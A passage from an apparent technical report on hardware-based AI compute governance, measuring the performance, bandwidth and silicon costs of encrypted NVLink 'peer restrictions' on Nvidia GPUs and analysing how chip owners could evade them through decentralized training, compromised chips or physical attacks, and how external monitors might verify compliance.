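The bounce buffer causes a bigger problem between servers. Normally, a network card reads data directly from a GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data for a GPU in another server has to go through both servers' CPUs. That path carries about 10 GB/s per GPU, a fifth of what a 50 GB/s network card can send. A peer restriction could avoid the detour by encrypting data in the network card. Petrie and Aarne note that modern cards can encrypt up to 100 GB/s. But all four firms tested single servers, so their results don't show how much either approach would slow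 a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

### How much NVLink itself slows down

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink on four B200s:

| Test | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading another GPU's memory with dedicated copying hardware | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Reading another GPU's memory with the main processors | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Adding up results from all the GPUs (all-reduce) | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
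| Sending different data to each of the other GPUs (all-to-all) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| One short write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | +10.8 microseconds |

The copying figures are far above one GPU's 900 GB/s, probably because they add up all 12 sender-receiver pairs. That would make the unprotected speed about 764 GB/s per pair. The published table gives a 10% loss for the all-reduce and all-to-all tests, but its bandwidth figures imply losses of 16% and 13%, respectively.

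These losses include everything that confidential mode does to NVLink traffic, not just encryption. Verma and Drean's comparison with Hopper helps isolate the effect of encryption, because Hopper has a confidential mode but doesn't encrypt NVLink. The Hopper H200s lost 6% of their bandwidth in this mode, and each exchange took 9 to 13 microseconds longer. The B300s, which encrypt NVLink, lost 11%, and each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer.

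The difference between the two suggests that encryption reduces bandwidth by about 5 percentage points and adds a microsecond or two to each exchange. Verma and Drean attribute the rest of the delay to Nvidia's closed firmware, which does extra work for each exchange in confidential mode.

This is a rough estimate because the two GPUs differ in other ways. A B300's NVLink is twice as fast as an H200's, so the same fixed delay wastes a larger share of its bandwidth, and 5 points may be too high. But Asad and Grunseid's 18% loss has no Hopper result to compare with, and encryption might account for more of it. A better test would leave confidential mode on and turn off only the NVLink encryption, but none of the firms ran one.

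### Running a finished model

Asad and Grunseid's most carefully repeated test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights. The model handled 32 requests at a time, each with a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an answer of 2,048 tokens. They ran each setting five times. With the model split across eight GPUs, the protection reduced its speed by 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. With four GPUs, the reduction was 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange.

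The loss depended heavily on the length of the answer. In single runs on eight GPUs, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. A model reads the whole prompt at once, which sends a lot of data over NVLink, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which sends very little. When the answer is longer, reading the prompt is a smaller share of the work.

NVIDIA's results are in the same range. It tested Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, in 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests. The average loss of speed was 3.9%. Its headline claim of up to 98% of normal speed matches its best results, but only two of the 14 combinations lost 2% or less.

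Nvidia doesn't state how many GPUs ran Qwen3.5, but it must have used at least two, because at one byte per weight the model needs more memory than a single B300 has. Nvidia also ran the unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. This may have slowed the baseline, which would make the slowdown from the protection look smaller.

### Why the training results differ

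A restriction on cluster size would mainly affect training, where the results vary more. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of their own on eight B200s, with these times per step:

| Model and number format | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 43 billion weights, divided into experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
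| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

Verma and Drean report lost speed instead of extra time, which gives a slightly smaller percentage for the same slowdown. By this measure, the three runs lost 10%, 12% and 19% of their speed. Their headline figure of 10 to 13% leaves out the 8-bit run.

Verma and Drean fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on new data:

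| GPUs | Model | All weights updated | Small added set of weights updated (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s, NVLink unencrypted | Gemma 4 31B | 18% slower | 32% slower |
| Eight B300s, NVLink encrypted | Llama 3.3 70B | 21% slower | 30% slower |

Some of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the kind of training. LoRA does less arithmetic per step, but the CPU still sends the GPUs many of the same commands, so delays in sending them matter more. In confidential mode on the B300s, sending one command took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. The two studies also used different training software, and one program may send commands more efficiently than the other.

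The sources also disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the training loss entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs, but their numbers make this doubtful. In their all-reduce test, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, so each exchange took 19% longer. For that alone to explain the 16-bit run's slowdown, the run would have to spend about 71% of each step waiting for NVLink. The 8-bit run took 24% longer, which exceeds the 19% expected even if it did nothing but communicate. This calculation doesn't rule out their explanation, because the exchange test used four GPUs while the training used eight, and short messages slow down more than long ones. Still, some of the loss probably came from the CPU.

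Consistent with this, the H200s lost 18 to 32% of their training speed without NVLink encryption, about as much as the B300s lost with it. The two GPU types were tested on different models, with one run per setting, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

We can instead use the NVLink measurements to estimate how much a peer restriction would slow training. Suppose a training run spends 30% of each step waiting for NVLink. If encryption reduces bandwidth by 5%, as the Hopper comparison suggests, each step takes 1.6% longer. If it reduces bandwidth by 16%, as in the all-reduce test, each step takes 5.6% longer. At $3 per GPU-hour, a 5% slowdown on 32,768 GPUs would cost about $118,000 a day.

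Developers might accept that if they had to. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, at 5% if regulation requires it, and at 20% if an organization's leaders support the goal.

### What it costs to lose the switches' help

Encryption can also make the GPUs send more data, because an NVSwitch chip can't add up partial results that it can't read. Asad and Grunseid report that Blackwell's confidential mode blocks multicast, the feature the switch relies on for this addition, and Verma and Drean report the same. Verma and Drean say that Hopper's confidential mode still supports multicast, but Nvidia's operations guide lists it as unsupported there too.

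Without the switches' help, the GPUs have to do the adding themselves, often by passing partial sums and then totals around a ring. For $n$ GPUs that each start with $S$ bytes, each GPU sends

$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,S$$

bytes. With eight GPUs, that is 1.75 times $S$. If the switch does the adding, each GPU ideally sends its data only about once.

Suppose eight B200s each have 100 megabytes of partial results:

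| Method | Time at full link speed |
|---|---|
| Switch adds the results, no encryption | 111 microseconds |
| GPUs add the results in a ring, no encryption | 194 microseconds |
| GPUs add the results in a ring, encryption takes 11% of bandwidth | 218 microseconds |

In this idealized case, losing the switch adds 83 microseconds, while encryption adds 24. The GPUs also have to use some of their own processing power for the additions.

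Real losses seem to be smaller. With four GPUs, a ring sends 1.5 times as much data as a method that adds in the switch, so losing the switch's help should have reduced the all-reduce test's speed by a third before counting encryption, but the measured drop was 16%. The unprotected test may not have used the switch for adding, or its messages may have been too short for bandwidth to matter much. None of the four firms measured the effect of multicast separately.

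The loss also depends on how engineers divide the model, and is largest for tensor parallelism, which adds up results in every layer. The loss is small when GPUs mainly send text to different experts, because each GPU sends different data to each of the others, so the switch has nothing to add. A peer restriction that included the switches in the approved group would avoid the loss.

### How many extra bytes PCIe encryption sends

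Nvidia doesn't publish the format of an encrypted NVLink packet, but the PCIe format is public. *Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems* (Manocha, 2025) shows that IDE adds a prefix to the front of each packet and a tag to the end. The 4-byte prefix identifies the stream and the key set and, according to SemiWiki, has a bit that shows whether the packet carries a tag. The tag takes 12 bytes. Encryption doesn't change the length of the data.

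Several packets can share one tag. If $k$ packets share a tag and each has a 16-byte header and $d$ bytes of data, the extra traffic is

$$\frac{4 + 12/k}{16 + d}$$

| Data in each packet | Extra bytes, one tag per packet | Extra bytes, one tag per eight packets |
|---|---|---|
| None (a read request) | 100% | 34% |
| 64 bytes | 20% | 6.9% |
| 256 bytes | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 512 bytes | 3.0% | 1.0% |

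These figures leave out an optional checksum and the bytes that PCIe uses to manage the link. PCIe 6.0 arranges packets differently, so its exact overhead would differ. For comparison, PCIe 6.0 already uses 20 of every 256 bytes, or 7.8%, for link management and error correction (Mazumder, *PCIe 6.0*, 2021).

For packets with 256 bytes of data, the overhead is close to the 5 points of bandwidth that NVLink seems to lose to encryption. Tags could therefore explain much of that loss, although NVLink may use a very different packet size.

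Sharing one tag among several packets saves bandwidth but delays the check, because the receiver can't verify the first packet until the last one arrives. CXL has the same tradeoff. In *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, Makaram and Harriman (2021) say that one tag covers five of CXL's small units in containment mode, which waits for the check, and 128 in skid mode, which doesn't. Each unit is 64 bytes, so the tag adds 3.8% to the data sent in containment mode and 0.15% in skid mode. A tag on every unit would add 19%. In *Questions from the “Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption” Webinar*, they call the effect of tagging every unit significant and undesirable.

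### How much silicon the encryption takes

Blackwell's NVLink already has encryption hardware, so restricting which chips may connect would not require adding any. To match the B200's NVLink bandwidth, a chip without this hardware would need encryption engines that can handle 900 GB/s in each direction (1,800 GB/s in total).

Neustadter (2022), in *Protecting Data over PCIe & CXL in Cloud Computing*, says that Synopsys lets chip designers adjust its engines to save either area or time, but gives no sizes. Research papers do give sizes, for engines that encrypt memory:

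| Source | Area of one engine | Speed of one engine | Area needed for 1,800 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tessera* (28 nm process) | 0.04 mm² | 22.4 GB/s | 3.2 mm² |
| *SecDDR* (45 nm process) | 0.15 mm² | 6.6 GB/s | 41 mm² |
| *SEALing Neural Network Models* (earlier designs) | Over 1 mm² | About 8 GB/s | Over 225 mm² |

The figures come from *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting AI models on small devices; *SecDDR* (2022), a design for secure memory chips; and *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020), which gives typical sizes for engines at the time. The last column scales each figure up to a B200's link speed.

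The two dies in a B200 have a combined area of roughly 1,600 mm², so the totals range from 0.2% to 14% of the GPU. A new chip would probably need something closer to the low end, because Blackwell's manufacturing process is much finer than 28 nm and would shrink any of these engines considerably. However, *Tessera*'s engine encrypts but doesn't produce authentication tags. Petrie and Aarne estimate that authentication takes about half as much work as encryption, so adding it would raise the 3.2 mm² to about 4.8 mm².

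Petrie and Aarne also estimated that encrypting and authenticating all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. They counted about 75 operations per byte and compared the total with the number of operations the GPU can do. This is an order-of-magnitude figure, and dedicated engines should do better because they don't need the flexibility of a general processor.

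Encryption should also use little power. At *Tessera*'s figure of 0.5 picojoules per bit, encrypting 1,800 GB/s would take about 7 watts. For comparison, a B200 in one of Asad and Grunseid's unprotected training runs drew 960 watts. They found that confidential mode didn't raise the GPUs' power use, and sometimes lowered it because the GPUs spent more time waiting.

The engines add very little delay. AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which the engine can prepare before the data arrives. *Tessera* projects that encryption will then add one or two clock cycles, or a few nanoseconds at most. Checking tags takes longer, but Asad and Grunseid measured 10.8 microseconds for a short write, thousands of times more than encryption should need. This supports Verma and Drean's view that most of the delay comes from firmware, which Nvidia could perhaps improve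 without changing the chip.

### Would authentication without secrecy be cheaper?

A peer restriction has to keep unapproved chips out, but it may not need to keep the data secret. AES-GCM can produce authentication tags for data without encrypting it, as Intel (2024) explains in a guide to its network encryption hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that skipping encryption would avoid about two-thirds of the work, reducing the load on an H100 from about 3% of its computing power to 1%.

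Leaving the data unencrypted but still authenticated would save little elsewhere. The tags take up the same number of bytes either way, and the receiver still has to check them. Switches still couldn't add up partial results, because the tags would no longer match the changed data.

Leaving the data readable would also weaken the restriction. If GPU A is approved and GPU B is not, A would reject anything B sent, but B could still read everything A sent. A's rejection of B's data would hinder training, which needs data to flow both ways, but it might not stop an owner from running a finished model. A could compute the first half of the layers and B the second half, and B could send the answer straight to the CPU instead of back to A. Encryption would prevent this and require only a modest amount of extra silicon.

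A chip without enough encryption hardware could check only a random sample of its traffic, which Petrie and Aarne suggest as a much less demanding option. If A checked one packet in 100 and B couldn't predict which one, B would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of sending 1,000 forged packets undetected. A training run sends far more packets than that, so A would almost certainly detect B within moments. But sampling wouldn't stop B from reading A's data.

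## What would a peer check fail to stop, and what would it hide?

A peer check would make it hard to build one large, tightly connected cluster from chips that an authority had approved only for small ones. It would do much less against an owner who spread training across many small groups linked over the internet. By 2026, developers had trained a model with 72 billion weights this way, using groups as small as eight GPUs. The check's encryption would also make it harder for inspectors to read a cluster's traffic.

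### Data can take another route

If GPUs A and B refuse to open an NVLink connection, data can still travel between them through the CPU or the data-center network. O'Gara and colleagues expect the detour through the CPU to slow training. On a DGX B200, the PCIe links used for this detour have about one fourteenth of NVLink's speed. This would greatly slow tensor parallelism, but it would have less effect on averaging gradients once per step.

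O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe connections to deter owners from using them to bypass the check. This would also hurt owners who follow the rules. Yin and Wang found that such delays can slow a running language model considerably.

Encrypting everything that leaves the chip, on every link, would be a more thorough response. But a model's answers have to reach people, so each chip needs at least one path to devices outside its group. The authority could only limit that path's speed, and newer training methods can work over very slow connections.

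### Training that needs little communication

In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups then average their accumulated changes. Averaging every 30 steps instead of every step cuts the number of exchanges 30-fold.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined this with heavy compression. Each participant had at least eight B200s and exchanged updates over ordinary internet connections. From every block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

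$$\frac{64 \times (2 + 12)}{4{,}096} \approx 0.22 \text{ bits per weight}$$

For 72 billion weights, that comes to about 2 GB per update, compared with 288 GB at 32 bits per weight.

The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and still did better on some other tests, so the model was far from the frontier.

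Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run of its kind as of mid-2026. Lidin and colleagues describe it that way, as does the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Two other projects report larger models. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion weights, but the developers stopped training it after about two days. 0G, a company that sells decentralized computing, cites a run with 107 billion weights but presents it as a demonstration of its training framework.

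The estimates of each run's arithmetic in this table use a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token. INTELLECT-1 is an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Typical group | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Eight H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
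| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | One A100 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

A permit for eight connected chips would have covered a typical Covenant-72B participant. The proposed limit of 1 GB/s on traffic leaving a fixed set of chips would have delayed each update by about two seconds.

Orion-100B's developers trained it without grouping GPUs, by splitting the model itself across single GPUs in five US data centers. Cruz reports that training ran at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place, or about 53% after counting the pauses to combine updates. At 53%, an owner would need roughly twice as many chips to finish in the same time.

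An authority could set a much lower speed limit, but a lower limit would soon interfere with ordinary use. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that a busy GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that chatbot services add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. Eight such GPUs would send 3.2 megabytes per second. A limit that allowed this would also let out a 2 GB update about every ten minutes, while INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. The limit could be somewhat lower if operators packed their answers more tightly.

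The better reply is that training over the internet is still much smaller in scale than centralized training. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ operations at which a former US executive order required developers to report a training run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that earlier internet-trained models used about 1,000 times less computing than centralized training, and Covenant-72B used less than twice as much as the largest of those models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) leaves open whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

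That gap is less reassuring if the rule sets a low threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a proposed international agreement that would ban initial training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Covenant-72B used almost half that many. Large companies are also developing these methods. Google DeepMind (2026) reports a system that trains over internet-scale bandwidth and finished more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. Ansari warns that if this continues, frontier training could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

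Other rules could cover some of what a peer check would miss. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that making owners register their clusters would make evasion harder and easier to detect. O'Gara and colleagues expect low-communication training to do less damage to location checks and to licenses that each chip needs to run. A chip without a license can't contribute to training, however little it communicates.

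### Chips that never had the check

O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are producing AI chips without such mechanisms in growing numbers, and that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have chip projects of their own. New Nvidia GPUs could block connections to any of these chips, but the chips could still connect to one another.

Part of this problem would go away as older chips stop being useful for frontier training. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Low-communication training could keep older chips useful for longer. Google DeepMind's system can mix two generations of TPU in one run, and Orion-100B used A100s, two generations older than Blackwell. New manufacturers are harder to deal with, because a country that objected to the restriction could buy or make chips without it.

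### A few compromised chips can join separate groups

Suppose an owner has two approved groups of 1,024 chips and compromises one chip in each. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could carry averaged gradients between the groups, so that the groups could train a single model together. The other 2,046 chips would work normally and hold valid credentials. If an inspector examined 100 chips at random, there would be about a one in ten chance of including at least one compromised chip.

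This makes a peer check more fragile than an off-switch, which stops a chip from working without a current license. To get around an off-switch, the owner would have to compromise every chip it wanted to use.

Smaller groups would increase the number of chips that have to be compromised. Joining 10,000 chips would take about ten compromised chips with groups of 1,024, and 1,250 with groups of eight. But small groups would also inconvenience owners whose legitimate work needs more chips.

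### The owner has the chips in hand

An owner under a restriction has unlimited physical access to its chips and can practice attacks on spare ones. Nvidia didn't design its protections to stop such an owner. The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Destroying 100 GPUs while practicing would cost $2.5 million at $25,000 each, or 0.1% of the price of a 100,000-GPU cluster.

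Researchers have reportedly breached confidential-computing hardware through physical access. Researchers also reported flaws in PCIe IDE in late 2025, including the missing check that CERT/CC described.

How much protection a chip needs depends on its owner. O'Gara and colleagues use the CNAS report's distinction between owners who spend little on attacks, those who spend heavily but want to avoid getting caught, and those who don't care who finds out. Seals that reveal tampering could deter an owner who wants to avoid getting caught, if inspectors visit. They would do little against a government that had openly abandoned an agreement.

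The sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would be a stronger defense. If it detected tampering, it would erase the chip's secrets, including its private signing key. Erasing the key would be enough to enforce a peer restriction, because the chip couldn't prove its identity to approved peers without it. The enclosure could also disable the chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses.

Some security devices already erase their keys this way, but much of the research on hardware security concerns small, low-power chips. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure also makes repairs harder and can raise false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm per century, a cluster of 32,768 chips would still have almost one a day. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise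 on security.

Another approach is to spread the protection across the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling some operation that the chip needs. A block works as follows:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to an authority.
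3. The authority signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature.
4. A valid license adds to the block's allowance, and each operation uses some of it up.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

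Petrie designed these blocks as an off-switch, but some could control how data moves through the chip, so they might also enforce a membership rule. They would protect a peer check less completely than a license check, which needs only the authority's public key and so has no secret to steal. To prove its identity to peers, a chip must have a private key, and the blocks wouldn't stop someone who extracted that key from using it elsewhere.

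Neither approach has to make evasion impossible. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. If compromising a chip cost $100,000, unlocking 10,000 would use up the whole budget. Under a peer check with groups of 1,024, the same project could connect 10,000 approved chips for about $1 million. Making each chip more expensive to compromise therefore strengthens an off-switch far more than a peer check, unless the groups are very small.

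### Encrypted links also shut out inspectors

Countries that agreed to limit AI development might want to verify what each other's chips were computing, as well as which ones were connected. Cankaya and colleagues propose doing this from outside the chips. A monitoring device on the data center's outside connections would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner kept the original data. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and have the owner send the matching data to a separate verification cluster, which would rerun the work without showing the inspectors the data.

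The main attraction of optical splitters is that neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Each side gets its own copy of the signals, so both can check what the device does. A peer check, by contrast, depends entirely on the chips' own hardware and firmware.

Encrypting the data center's internal links would interfere with this. Cankaya and colleagues would normally put the device just inside the data center, after a gateway has removed the encryption used on the internet. If the data stays encrypted all the way to the servers, the device can hash only the encrypted data. They are also working on monitors that could capture the numbers chips exchange during training over the links inside a cluster, but a peer restriction would encrypt those links.

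The monitor could still measure how much data moved and when. O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier training has recognizable communication patterns, but Ansari cites research finding that developers could probably disguise them.

### Would giving inspectors the keys help?

Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the owner store its session keys with its records. The verification cluster could decrypt the recorded traffic once those keys were no longer in use. Storing the keys would be easy, since one for every pair in a group of 1,024 chips, or 523,776 keys, would take up only about 17 megabytes.

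A peer restriction complicates this because an owner who had the keys while they were in use could load them into an unapproved chip. Each chip could instead encrypt its expired keys so that only the verification cluster could read them. This wouldn't weaken the restriction, because an expired key can't admit a ninth chip. But the inspectors would have to rely on the chips to provide the right keys, which gives up much of the advantage of monitoring from outside.

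The choice of keys is also a problem, because keys look random and an owner who chose them freely could use them to hide messages. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the owner and the inspectors might generate each key together. Each side would commit to a random number and then reveal it, and they would combine the two. For example, if the owner committed to 1011 and the inspectors to 0110, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match would give 1101. Neither side could control the result, but both would know it, so the owner would have the live key that a peer restriction must keep secret from the owner.

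A more promising arrangement is to encrypt only the links between approved chips, leave other traffic unencrypted, and put the monitor where that traffic enters and leaves the data center. The chips would limit the size of each group, and the monitor would record what passed between data centers, including the updates that low-communication training needs. An owner would then have to explain a 2 GB transfer every few minutes. The monitor could still miss some data, such as data hidden in models' answers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, the owner of a 200,000-GPU cluster could hide about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.
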